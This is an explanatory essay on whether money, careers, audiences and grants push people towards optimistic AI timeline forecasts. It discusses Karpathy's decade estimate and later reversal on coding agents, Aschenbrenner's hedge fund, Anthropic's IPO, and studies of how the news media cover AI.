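# Optimism about AI progress: what authors gain from it and what the evidence on near-term capabilities shows

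## What is the difference between a claim that pays and a claim that is true?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) raise money on the expectation that their systems will soon do far more than they do today. Many of the people who tell the public how fast AI is advancing work for those companies, hold shares in them, or write for readers who follow the field closely. Critics see this as a reason to disbelieve them, and defenders answer that a prediction can make its author rich and still come true. An optimistic claim here is a claim that AI capabilities are advancing fast or will soon reach a high level, whether or not the result will be good. Some people who make such claims expect a disaster. An incentive is a gain or loss in money, reputation, work or access that depends on what a person says, whether or not it is true.

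In the October 2025 podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy whether the AI industry was building more computing capacity than anyone would use. Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and led the computer vision team for Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, did not think so. He called himself an optimist who sounded gloomy only because so many posts he read on Twitter made no sense to him. He attributed a lot of those posts to fundraising and a lot to people "converting attention to money on the internet". He named no company and described no case, so this was an experienced insider's guess about motives.

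### Why Karpathy expected agents to take a decade

Some people in the industry had declared 2025 the year of agents. An agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, usually with a large language model (LLM) at its core. An LLM is a system that learns from text to predict what comes next. Karpathy thought it would be the decade of agents, for technical reasons that had nothing to do with anyone's motives. He had in mind something like an employee or an intern, and he said the existing agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle more than text, couldn't use a computer competently, and couldn't learn continually.

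Continual learning lets a person who masters the office filing system on Monday still know it on Tuesday. An LLM starts every session from the same fixed state, so it loses whatever it worked out the day before unless someone puts it back into the context window, the text the model can take in at one time. Karpathy compared the missing step to sleep, during which, as he pictured it, the brain distils the day's experience into lasting changes.

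While writing nanochat, a ChatGPT clone of about 8,000 lines, Andrej Karpathy found coding agents useful for boilerplate but of no net use for most of the rest. He had written his own routine to keep eight processors in step, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. This mattered for his timeline, meaning his forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability. The usual argument for a very short timeline is that AI will soon do AI research, which means writing code that nobody has written before.

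Karpathy described progress on self-driving at Tesla as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and so on. He said each further nine takes the same amount of work, although it removes only a tenth as many failures as the one before. A truck at Carnegie Mellon University drove itself in 1986. Around 2014, Karpathy took a faultless ride in an early Waymo car and thought the product was close, but it took many more years. His team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years. At that pace, going from a demonstration that works 90% of the time to a product that works 99.999% of the time would take roughly seven to ten years. Karpathy didn't make this calculation. He said he had watched people make predictions for about fifteen years, and that when he averaged it out, it felt like a decade. A range of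 dates with probabilities would have been more useful than that single round number.

### Speakers and machines

Unlike the remarks about memory and reliability, the remark about fundraising is about the speakers, not the machines. Even if every founder on Karpathy's Twitter timeline were exaggerating to close a funding round, continual learning might still arrive in two years, because the research does not depend on the founders' honesty. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, wished for a debate in which people could accept both that the marketing is false and that AI will transform the world, perhaps disastrously, within five to twenty years.

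Forecast timelines could be far too short even if nobody gained from them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, predicted that radiologists would lose their jobs to image recognition. Karpathy cited this as a prediction that had turned out very wrong, since the number of radiologists is growing. His explanation, which doesn't involve money, was that radiology is a messy job that involves much more than reading images.

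Whether fundraising drives the claims is a separate question from whether agents are a decade away, and a complete answer to one would leave the other open. The first requires looking at who was raising money, when, and whether the same people talked differently in private. The second requires looking at how often agents fail and whether they retain anything they learn.

Readers immediately confused what pays with what is true. One chief executive quoted by Fortune (2025) thought that if Karpathy's interview did not pop the AI bubble, nothing would. Karpathy then explained that ten years should count as a very bullish timeline for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions vary, and the predicted dates vary with them. Karpathy uses the definition he remembers from OpenAI's early days, a system that can do any economically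 valuable task at human level or better, and he considers leaving out physical work, as most people now do, a major concession. Miessler (2025), in *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, objected that this was the wrong definition for the moment and that the debate depended on it. Definitions of "agent" also varied. The programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before he heard the interview. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he agreed that agents able to replace a human employee were not coming that year, but pointed out that coding agents that run software tools in a loop already existed.

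### Mowshowitz's reply

In his newsletter post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a decade "seems like an eternity" for solving the problems on Karpathy's list, though he found it less strange if the target was full AGI. He doubted that continual learning was a distinct missing ability, since in principle one can put everything the system needs to remember into the context window, and developers had so far put remarkably little effort into better memory. He thought people were better at learning from few examples, but believed there were ways around that too.

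Mowshowitz objected mainly to Karpathy's reasoning that the changes between 2015 and 2025 were a fair guide to those between 2025 and 2035. Karpathy had once rebuilt a digit-reading network from 1989 with algorithms from 33 years later. This halved its errors, but further gains also required more data and computation. He concluded that no single factor dominates and that all of them have to improve together. Mowshowitz answered that developers can make up for a lag in one factor by spending more on the others, that investment had become enormous, and that AI was already speeding up AI research. Their main disagreement is over whether progress feeds on itself, because if it does, the pace of the last decade is the wrong measure for the next.

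The "march of nines" argument held up better. Mowshowitz did not dispute that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, and said only that Waymo already "works great" and that its economics would follow. He put its weekly rides at 100,000 in August 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025, still a tiny share of American car trips. A product can evidently be worth paying for several nines before it is finished. In the interview itself, Patel had objected that the hard part of self-driving was basic perception and common sense, which LLMs now supply without extra work. Karpathy granted that software spreads far more easily than cars, but he did not believe that the general ability came without extra work.

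Mowshowitz also conceded that the agents' weakness at unfamiliar code was real evidence for longer timelines, and that much of the marketing was nonsense. Karpathy had complained that reputable people keep predicting too much too soon. Mowshowitz replied that specific predictions do fail, but that AI as a whole had advanced much faster than generally expected since 2018.

### What Karpathy has said since

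Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within about two months. In a post that Code with Andrea (2026) reproduced, he wrote that someone had handed out a "powerful alien tool" without a manual. On 26 January 2026, Karpathy (2026) wrote in *LLM Coding Notes* that in November he had written about 80% of his code by hand or with autocomplete and left 20% to agents, and that in December the proportions had reversed. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he thought that agents, especially Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that month. He still found them prone to wrong assumptions and bloated code, and he expected plenty of "AI hype productivity theater" in 2026 alongside the real gains. On 26 February, Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that, with some caveats, coding agents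 "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

Steady gains in reliability can produce a jump like this. If each step of a twenty-step task succeeds 90% of the time, and failures are independent, the agent finishes the task about 12% of the time. At 99% a step, it finishes about 82% of the time. That extra nine can turn a tool that is more trouble than it is worth into one that a programmer relies on all day. So Karpathy could be right that each nine takes the same amount of work and still be surprised by how suddenly the tool became useful.

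In March 2026 Karpathy predicted that every leading AI laboratory would use agents to improve the training of its models. He had let an agent adjust the training code and initial settings of a small language model, all of it in 630 lines of Python (Fortune, 2026). Fortune pointed out that the agent was improving a much smaller model, not itself, and Karpathy acknowledged that the job is far more complex at the scale of a leading laboratory. He nevertheless called the remaining work "just engineering" and said it was going to work. Five months earlier, he had given agents' weakness at exactly this kind of code as one reason for a longer timeline.

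It is less clear how much of Karpathy's ten-year estimate still holds. The estimate was for an agent that could stand in for an employee, whereas his January and February posts are about programming. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, by Dubach, summarised later remarks in which Karpathy described the models as still very uneven, excellent at code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer during training, but foolish about whether to walk to a car wash fifty metres away. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reviewed the evidence of acceleration since the interview and found it less decisive than it first looked, partly because models still struggled with complex real-world tasks. Karpathy's reversal is one programmer's account of his own work, though it is a careful account and he had earlier said the opposite in public.

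Karpathy's own incentives also changed, but only after he had changed his mind. In October 2025 he was running Eureka Labs, an education company, and preparing a course on building LLMs. A suspicious reader could have applied his explanation to him, since he holds that education is useful before AGI and merely fun afterwards, so a distant AGI suited his business. He still had the same company when he changed his mind in December. He joined Anthropic, the developer of Claude, only in May 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic hires OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy to build next-generation Claude AI models*. His job there was to build a team that uses Claude to speed up research, according to Geo News' *Who is Andrej Karpathy?* An employer's interest is therefore a poor explanation of what he wrote between December and March.

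There is more reason for care with what Karpathy wrote in October 2026 than with what he wrote in January. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents that can tackle years* reported his view that advanced agents now do in weeks what would have taken some of the most experienced professionals years. He said most professionals still see "only a modest uplift", while a small sliver have the feeling of a curve going vertical. By then he worked for a company that was weeks from selling shares to the public, on 19 November. That doesn't make his statement false, but almost none of his readers could try the systems he described, so they had less to check it against than in January, when any programmer could run the tools he was writing about.

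### Lying, motivated reasoning and selection

Karpathy said that fundraising explained what he read, but he didn't say how. An incentive can slant what the public hears in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

Lying is the simplest way for a claim to pay without being true. A founder might show investors a demonstration that worked once in twenty attempts and call it typical. Karpathy distrusts all demonstrations, especially those that "someone cooked up just to show you". Because the speaker knows the truth, the remedy is to uncover it and deter concealment. Investors can run the system on tasks they choose, auditors can ask for the other nineteen attempts, and courts can punish false statements.

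Motivated reasoning is sincere reasoning that drifts towards the conclusion that suits the reasoner. For example, an engineer whose savings are in her employer's shares might read ten studies of AI progress, look for flaws only in the five discouraging ones, and then honestly report what she has come to believe. Penalties for lying would not affect her. It helps more if she writes down her forecast in advance, with a date and a probability, and somebody keeps score, or if a person with no shares reads the same studies. The "very reputable people" who Karpathy says keep getting timelines wrong may be reasoning this way, or they may simply have been mistaken, as he was about Waymo in 2014. One wrong forecast is not enough to tell which.

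A selection effect is a slant that comes from who enters a field or whom the public hears, and it can arise even if every speaker is honest and careful. Karpathy gave an example when he wrote, after the interview, that his timelines were five to ten times longer than those at a San Francisco AI house party or in his Twitter feed. He puts AGI ten years off, so the partygoers would expect it in one or two. Mowshowitz, who reads about AI for a living, found expectations of four to ten years in his own feed. People who expect AGI next year have more reason to move to San Francisco, and to post about it, than people who expect it in 2050. The remedy is to ask a different set of people, for instance by surveying a whole profession, including its members who never post.

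These mechanisms may well operate together, and AI safety writers have argued for years over whether "scam" is a fair word for the result. But the mechanisms could be just as strong in a field that was advancing very quickly as in one that had stalled, so they don't show how fast AI is progressing. Funding, audiences and careers are evidence on whether incentives favour optimistic claims about AI. Evidence on the pace of progress has to come from tests of the systems, such as measurements of how long a task they can finish, and from how earlier forecasts turned out.

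## Who is rewarded for saying that AI is advancing fast?

Investors, employers, audiences and foundations can all reward people who expect fast progress in AI. Rewards from investors are the easiest to document, because companies that sell shares to the public have to publish their accounts. Newsletter income, speaking fees and grants are much harder to trace.

### Investors

Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO) on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Cameron (2026) in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. The share price valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Analysts expected sales of about $54.7 billion in 2026 and $130 billion in 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). Buyers were paying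 roughly 26 times the year's sales, which makes little sense unless they expected sales to keep growing very fast.

A company gains directly when investors believe that its business will grow, and they can believe this without believing in AGI. An investor may think AGI is decades away and still buy the shares because she expects many more firms to start paying for the kind of model that already exists. Showing that an executive exaggerated a forecast to get a better price is much harder than showing that the company gains. It would require private documents, such as the forecasts executives gave one another while they were talking to investors.

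Talk of an AI slowdown can cost a company money. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, made remarks that fed investors' fears of a slowdown in AI development. *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (NDTV Profit, 2026) listed those fears among the pressures on AI shares that autumn. Investors were also worried about debt, the American midterm elections and a change of chief executive at the chipmaker Nvidia, so nobody can say how much of the fall their remarks caused.

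Amodei repeated the message on the day of the IPO. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* (2026), he promised to pace the training and release of AI systems for as long as safety required, and not to bend to business pressure. This is only partly a statement against interest, meaning one that could hurt the person making it and is therefore harder to explain by incentives. The promise could slow Anthropic's growth, but the company had already sold its shares at $83 by then, and promising to hold a technology back implies that it is powerful enough to need holding back. Amodei did not retract the claim that AI is advancing fast.

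Some scholars study how promises about technology attract money, in a field called hype studies. They argue that a bold forecast attracts investors, that their investment makes the forecast look credible, and that this credibility attracts more investors. This can happen whether the forecast is true or false. The investment can even help a forecast come true, since AI companies spend much of the money on the chips and data centres that make better models possible. But "hype" normally means public claims that overstate what a technology does or will soon do, and showing that a forecast is hype in this sense requires testing the technology, not just showing that the forecast raised money.

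### Staff

Anthropic pays its employees partly in shares and in options, which are rights to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance. According to totals Cameron took from the company's filings with the US securities regulator, employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy at an average price of $2.91, and other awards covering more than 1.1 billion shares. At the IPO price, all this was worth close to a quarter of a trillion dollars. Each $1 rise in the share price adds about $2.9 billion. According to IBTimes UK, the shares touched $115.10 on their first day and $73.85 six days later, so the holders lost about $120 billion on paper.

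Outsiders can only estimate how the company has divided this wealth. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, told Reuters that 598 employees other than the founders would hold at least $100 million each. Hindustan Times cited a CNBC figure of 400. Reuters reported that employees other than the founders could sell only up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35% after the company's results for 2026. Most of their wealth would therefore depend for months on what other people thought of AI's prospects.

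The filings are strong evidence of a stake, but they don't show how it affects anyone's opinions. Most of the holders never make a public forecast. For example, a job Anthropic advertised in May 2024 for an assistant to keep its leaders' calendars also came with stock. Motivated reasoning would be expected among the few who do speak in public, because their stake is so large. There is probably also a selection effect. An engineer who thought in 2023 that AI was about to stall had little reason to take a job that paid in options on an AI company, so the staff would lean towards optimism even if nobody changed their mind after joining. Comparing employees' forecasts from before they joined with their forecasts a few years later could separate the two effects.

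### Pressure at work

Equity gives technology workers a reason to be enthusiastic about AI, and firms can also punish those who aren't. In *The Majority AI View* (October 2025), the technology entrepreneur and writer Anil Dash reported that most people in technical jobs thought large language models were useful but absurdly overhyped, and were afraid to say so. Tangermann's *What Tech Insiders Actually Think of AI Is Extremely Revealing* quotes Dash's explanation that workers feared anyone who did not come across as an uncritical cheerleader would be making "a career-limiting move". Dash told readers outside the industry that they had received an extremely distorted picture of what its workers believed.

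If Dash is right, this is the strongest evidence on any of the channels, because it shows people expressing doubts about AI in private and enthusiasm in public. A large shareholding shows only that someone might be tempted to exaggerate their optimism.

His evidence is thin, though. In a passage that (Roughly) Daily (2025) reprinted, he based the claim on "virtually 100% of tech experts I talk to", and people tend to share their doubts with someone who has published his own. Karpathy got the opposite impression at San Francisco house parties, and neither man sampled systematically. An anonymous survey of engineers at several large firms, asking both what they believe and what they would tell a manager, would settle much of this.

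The pressure Dash described also concerns opinions of AI products rather than timelines. Tangermann wrote that technology leaders were threatening to fire employees who would not embrace AI. An employee could comply by using the tools every day and still think that AGI is thirty years away, but she would have to hide a low opinion of the tools. That opinion may have changed since, because Dash was writing about two months before Karpathy's reversal on coding agents.

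### Audiences

Like Karpathy, Dash saw people posting about AI to get attention. "Hustle bros" on LinkedIn and other social media tried to become influencers by repeating the company line, as they had earlier with the blockchain and the metaverse. This is plausible even for creators whom companies don't pay directly. A newsletter that predicts an upheaval within three years gives readers a reason to subscribe now, and a conference organiser will find it easier to sell tickets for a speaker who predicts one than for a speaker who expects little to change.

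Both men were describing an impression, however, and neither gave a figure for what optimism earns. Doubt can attract attention too. Karpathy's own estimate of a decade spread so widely because many listeners took it as a blow to the industry. Showing that audiences pay more for optimism would require comparing the subscriptions and fees of writers who expect AGI soon with those of equally prominent writers who don't. Until somebody does that, attention is the channel with the weakest evidence of a general reward for optimism, although it has been worth a great deal in single cases.

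### Grants, and the argument over a "scam"

Jessica Taylor, who had worked as an AI safety researcher, argued in her essay *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019) that several pressures pushed people towards predicting AGI soon. Her criticism was of the whole field, including charities and universities, which can look like neutral judges of how near AGI is because they have no share price.

She argued first that people seeking funds have a reason to predict AGI soon, because a project that may produce it in ten years is worth more to a funder than one that may produce it in fifty. The people who predict ten years are the ones who get to hire. She then argued that funders will spend more if a competing company or country might get there first. The rivalry also gives an organisation a respectable reason to keep its evidence secret, since publishing it would help the competitor, and outsiders then have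 to take the prediction on trust.

Taylor turned last to critics, using the example of Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Marcus had posted a remark by Yoshua Bengio, one of the method's pioneers, that deep learning had to be extended to cover reasoning and causality, and added that he himself had been saying much the same since 2012. Other researchers scolded him. Taylor examined the assumptions about good conduct in their replies and concluded that researchers treated public criticism as the mark of a bad colleague. If so, the public would hear too little such criticism.

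This step was the weakest. One of the researchers Taylor quoted replied that she had taken him slightly out of context, and that he was much more sceptical than Marcus about AGI arriving soon. Taylor apologised and added a note. Another reader thought the quarrel was about credit, because Marcus seemed to be claiming to have had the idea first, which people can resent whenever they expect AGI to arrive.

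Taylor's case also relied on her prior judgement that the technical arguments for AGI arriving soon lacked merit. She wrote that she would otherwise have produced a very different essay, or none. Someone who found those arguments strong could see the same funding and secrecy as a sensible response to a real prospect.

One of Taylor's critics objected to the word "scam", saying that a person who honestly reports a conclusion reached through unconscious bias is not running one. Taylor answered with the example of Bernie Madoff, whose investment business was a pyramid scheme. She said she did not know how far Madoff was aware of lying, but the scheme worked as it did regardless, and such schemes often depend on people not looking too closely at what they are doing. Her argument is fair as an account of the damage, but "scam" is still too strong a word for AI forecasts, since a pyramid scheme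 must fail when new money runs out, while a biased forecast may turn out to be correct.

The same critic agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits. Another participant replied that nonprofits and academics had even more reason than businesses to call a new technology extremely dangerous. Think tanks and universities provide knowledge and are more valuable when people want their advice, so they benefit when people expect a technology with great promise and great risks to arrive soon. The participant added that AI might still have great promise and great risks.

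Grants may reward saying that AI is advancing fast, because philanthropic foundations fund work on dangers that look near enough to be urgent. This argument rests on motive alone. Evidence that grants influence forecasts would include funders turning down able applicants because those applicants expected AGI late, or organisations shortening their forecasts after receiving a grant.

A further objection was that somebody could write an equally convincing essay to prove a bias towards long timelines, or towards either American political party. A list of the pressures on one side shows little until it is weighed against the pressures on the other. Taylor denied that she could have written such an essay equally well. She conceded that people were pulled towards mainstream opinion, which at the time included medium and long timelines, and said that one could model this along with the other distortions.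 She did not estimate which was larger, though the critic had asked for that comparison.

The mainstream view in 2019 was that AGI was far away. One reader listed leading researchers who had said so, among them Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Many of them remembered the AI winters, when funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much, and they feared another. Caution was the safer career choice for a scientist with a reputation to protect. Other readers pointed out that people who expected AGI soon might keep their reasons to themselves to avoid speeding it up. That would hide some of the best arguments for short timelines from the public.

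Six years later, in 2025, one participant returned to the exchange and admitted to having been far too pessimistic about the practical and economic effects of AI. The participant conceded that the "boosters" had been right about the direction, since people underrated AI in 2019 and it had a great deal of room to grow, but still thought that many of them argued badly and that AGI might have been the wrong name for what was coming. The participant had no obvious reason to flatter the industry. The concession does not show that anyone's date for AGI was right. But the incentives Taylor described were present throughout those six years, and a reader who had dismissed the optimists in 2019 because of them would have been wrong.

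### Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner is the most visible example of someone who forecast AGI and drew both attention and investment. He joined the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in February 2022 and left before the exchange collapsed. In 2023 he joined the OpenAI team that studied how to control very capable AI. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, an account he disputes, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*.

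In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. According to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?*, it argued that AGI could arrive within years and would reshape the world economy and the competition between states. Investors, researchers and officials read it closely. Later that year he started a hedge fund of the same name, though he had never worked as an investor. The fund bought shares in companies that would profit if AI created enormous demand for chips, memory, data centres and power stations.

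Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the 'Nostradamus of AI'* repeated the New York Times figure of $100 million for the fund's size at launch. A German stock-market article, *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), gave about $225 million and named Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, among the backers. Reports of the fund's peak size differ even more, partly because some include borrowed money and private holdings. The results below are the fund's own figures, as reported in the press.

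| Date | Size or result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2024 | $100 million, or about $225 million | Entrepreneur; *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* |
| 2025 | up 193% after fees | *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* |
| January to June 2026 | up 439% | The Decoder |
| Peak, July 2026 | about $30 billion, or $45 billion | Entrepreneur; The Decoder |
| After the July sale | about $8 billion, or $10 billion | Entrepreneur; NDTV Profit |
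| July to September 2026 | down 65% after fees | IBTimes UK |
| January to September 2026 | up 88.5% after fees | IBTimes UK |

The fund collapsed in July because of its borrowing. According to the German article, it held about four dollars of shares for each dollar of its own capital. At that ratio, a 10% fall in the shares costs the fund 40% of its capital, and a 25% fall costs all of it. When AI hardware shares dropped, the banks demanded more security for their loans, and Aschenbrenner sold nearly all the fund's publicly traded shares at a discount to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund. Some of those shares rose by 20% or more on the day of the sale. Days earlier, he had asked investors for new money by 1 August.

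The record is strong evidence that Aschenbrenner had a financial incentive to forecast fast progress. He had no investment results to show in 2024, so the essay was presumably much of what he had to offer clients. Investment returns explain only part of the fund's growth to $30 billion. Compounded, the gains reported for 2025 and the first half of 2026 would have turned $225 million into about $3.6 billion, so most of the rest must have come from new clients and loans. Fund managers usually earn a yearly fee on the money they manage and a share of the gains, so he could earn more from each client the forecast convinced.

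Aschenbrenner published the essay before he had a fund, so the fund's fees can't explain what he wrote unless he was already planning to start one. They may well help explain why he still says it. He gains when other people come to share his view and buy the same shares, but his fund loses money if the view is wrong, whereas an influencer loses little if a forecast fails. His stake makes it easier to believe that he is sincere, but it also gives readers more reason to watch for motivated reasoning.

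The returns are much weaker evidence about AGI, because they depended on which shares he bought, at what price, on what day and with how much borrowed money. The 439% gain shows that the share prices of AI hardware companies rose steeply, which would happen if AGI were near, but also in a spending boom on a technology that later levelled off. The July loss didn't refute him either. The Decoder observed that the construction he predicted is taking place, and that borrowing had forced him to sell just before some of the shares recovered. The fund bought AI shares again in September, and according to NDTV Profit every holding in its filing for the end of that month then fell, SharonAI by 58% in October alone. The filing doesn't show whether he kept them, and a month of falling prices doesn't show whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or in 2045.

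Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors again in late November 2026. Sen's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* quoted him as saying that many of the fund's predictions had come true after seeming "like science fiction two years ago", and that he had also learned how wrong the fund could be. Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says* noted that he promised never again to risk the fund's existence, "even if we are totally wrong". According to *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成* in the Hong Kong newspaper am730, he ended by forecasting that, unless governments ban AI, "a civilization of alien geniuses" will appear in 2028, and 2027 may be the last year that feels fairly normal.

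Aschenbrenner had a lot to gain if his readers believed this. Shortly before the letter, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that he was talking to banks and investors about relaunching the fund and borrowing again, and was considering raising outside money in 2027. The fund held an estimated $5 billion of Anthropic. In the letter he called Anthropic "shockingly cheap", according to IBTimes UK, although Bloomberg reported that he might move some of the fund's money out of it.

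His forecast for Anthropic's sales, unlike the one about alien geniuses, is precise enough to check. IBTimes UK reported that he projected annualised revenue of $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion if growth meets tighter limits. Annualised revenue is sales over a recent short period scaled up to a year, so these figures mean about $100 billion or $35 billion in a single month. Analysts expected $130 billion for the whole of 2027. Anthropic now has to publish its accounts, so by early 2028 anyone will be able to see which figure was closest.

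## Do news coverage and publishing favour optimistic claims about AI?

Most people who hear a forecast like Aschenbrenner's hear it from a journalist, who chose whether to report it, whom to ask about it and what to put in the headline. To see whether these choices favour optimism, researchers use content analysis, sorting a large set of articles by fixed rules, for example into positive, neutral and negative. The results look contradictory, with some studies finding enthusiasm and others caution. Most of these studies measured whether an article approves of AI, not whether it expects AI to advance fast.

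### Industry sources

For *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were prompted by a company's product, initiative or announcement, according to Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities.

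An article about a product launch can still be scathing, so these two figures alone don't show that journalists were credulous. The close reading is stronger evidence. Brennen and Nielsen concluded that the coverage often amplified self-interested claims about AI's value and often gave little sense that its effects were disputed. They also noticed that journalists tended to lump many separate technologies together into what the researchers called a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence" that could solve nearly any problem. That is an optimistic claim in the sense used here, although it has no date.

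Nielsen compared this with later work. A Canadian team found that technology news leaned towards optimism and that newspapers treated AI more as business than as science. Saba Rebecca Brause and her colleagues reviewed 30 published studies and found that coverage mostly evaluated AI positively and emphasised economics. But many people in the technology industry told Nielsen privately that coverage was relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots, and the computer scientist Zachary Lipton called it "sensationalised crap". Nielsen sided with the studies, one of which he had helped to produce.

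Industry's share was even larger in a more recent count. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people quoted in New York Times articles from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. She also noticed that the newspaper called company insiders "AI experts" and a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

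The 33% and 67% figures don't show a doubling, because the British researchers counted sources across six outlets, while Barakat counted people quoted in one newspaper over three months. She also did not report how many articles she read. She works for The Maybe, a firm that studies the power of technology companies, so she had a view of her own on the subject. A newspaper can also quote people without endorsing them. One of her examples is an article about a court throwing out a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company X, which is not flattering to the industry.

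### When only the vendor speaks

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) recorded both the tone and the sources of 208 articles, which are needed to test whether industry sources make an article more favourable to AI. The sample had 60 articles from the New York Times, 48 from the Washington Post and 100 from the Wall Street Journal. Three graduate students read the full texts and generally agreed well with one another. The articles appeared between July 2021 and June 2022, so they all predate ChatGPT.

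Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Most of that lead comes from the Wall Street Journal, where benefits dominated in 58% of articles and costs in 27%. Costs dominated more often than benefits in the New York Times (43% to 38%) and the Washington Post (50% to 29%). Weighting the three newspapers equally gives about 42% for benefits and 40% for costs.

The choice of sources made a much larger difference. Of the 52 articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% stressed benefits. The share was 46% among articles that also cited somebody without a stake, and 12% among the 41 articles that cited nobody with a stake. The researchers counted university scientists as having a stake if they were building the system, so a stake could be attachment to one's own work as well as money.

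The gap, 37 of 52 articles against 5 of 41, is far too wide to be due to chance, but it is only a correlation. The subject of an article may determine both its sources and its tone, since a reporter writing about a new product will naturally call the company that makes it, while one investigating police use of facial recognition will call other people. About a fifth of the articles with only interested sources still stressed costs, because the writers added their own criticism. That share was 38% at the New York Times and 7% at the Wall Street Journal.

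Vicsek and colleagues also looked for hype, which they defined as grandiose language combined with a rising volume of coverage. They found little grandiose language, usually one or two sentences from someone in the industry. Disappointment was more common and sometimes ran through a whole article, as in a New York Times piece about the failed promises of IBM's Watson. The volume of coverage had fallen since 2019. Over half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared.

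ChatGPT came out five months after the last of these articles. Anyone who relied on the sober coverage of 2022 to predict the next two years would have expected far too little progress, so restrained coverage isn't necessarily accurate either.

### More coverage and more danger

After ChatGPT launched, the press wrote about AI far more often and with more alarm. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analyses 5,846 articles from 18 free news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India, from the six months before and after the launch. Software labelled the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk, and AI's role in it.

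Language about danger appeared in 37.7% of the articles before the launch and 44.8% after it. Two people read 200 sentences about danger from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Much of the change came from worries about particular abuses, such as fraud, but mentions of broad, unspecified threats also roughly doubled.

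These proportions don't show how much coverage grew. The researchers' monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. By that measure, articles with no danger language rose from about 80 a month to about 465, so readers came across many more untroubled stories as well as more alarming ones.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, found that English-language news coverage of AI was more negative in North America than in China, India or the Middle East. They collected 8,924 articles from twelve outlets across the four regions, published from January 2022 to September 2024, and had two language models state the moral of each story in a sentence, reduce it to keywords and rate the story's tone. North American morals tended to be about scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed, while those from elsewhere tended to be about development, prosperity and cooperation. The share of negative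 articles was 33.1% in North America and between 12.8% and 14.7% in the other three regions.

To test whether American journalists were worried about AI in particular or negative in general, Piper and Pearman added 4,000 articles in which AI wasn't the main subject. North American articles were more negative in this set too, at 40.8%. North American stories about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than stories elsewhere, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points after the researchers adjusted for tone. They concluded that most of the caution reflected the habits of North American news.

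The wording the researchers published asks the models how a story represents AI. If they used the same wording for the comparison articles, the 40.8% is a poor measure of how gloomy American news is in general, because many of those articles mentioned AI only in passing or matched the search by accident (as "Air India" would). The models also agreed only weakly to moderately on which keywords were most common, although human readers found most of the keywords relevant.

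The contrast between regions also partly reflects different press systems. One of the two Chinese outlets was the state-run China Daily. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that an earlier analysis of Chinese state-aligned media found pride and optimism and almost no mention of risk. State control can't explain the coverage in India, where the newspapers are not state-run but were about as positive as the Chinese ones.

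### Headlines and business news

Coverage of AI is most favourable in studies of headlines and business reporting. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analysed 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and classed 18.3% as positive, 5.1% as negative and the rest as neither. Two of the five main themes were shares and investment, and market growth and forecasts, where good news usually means rising figures.

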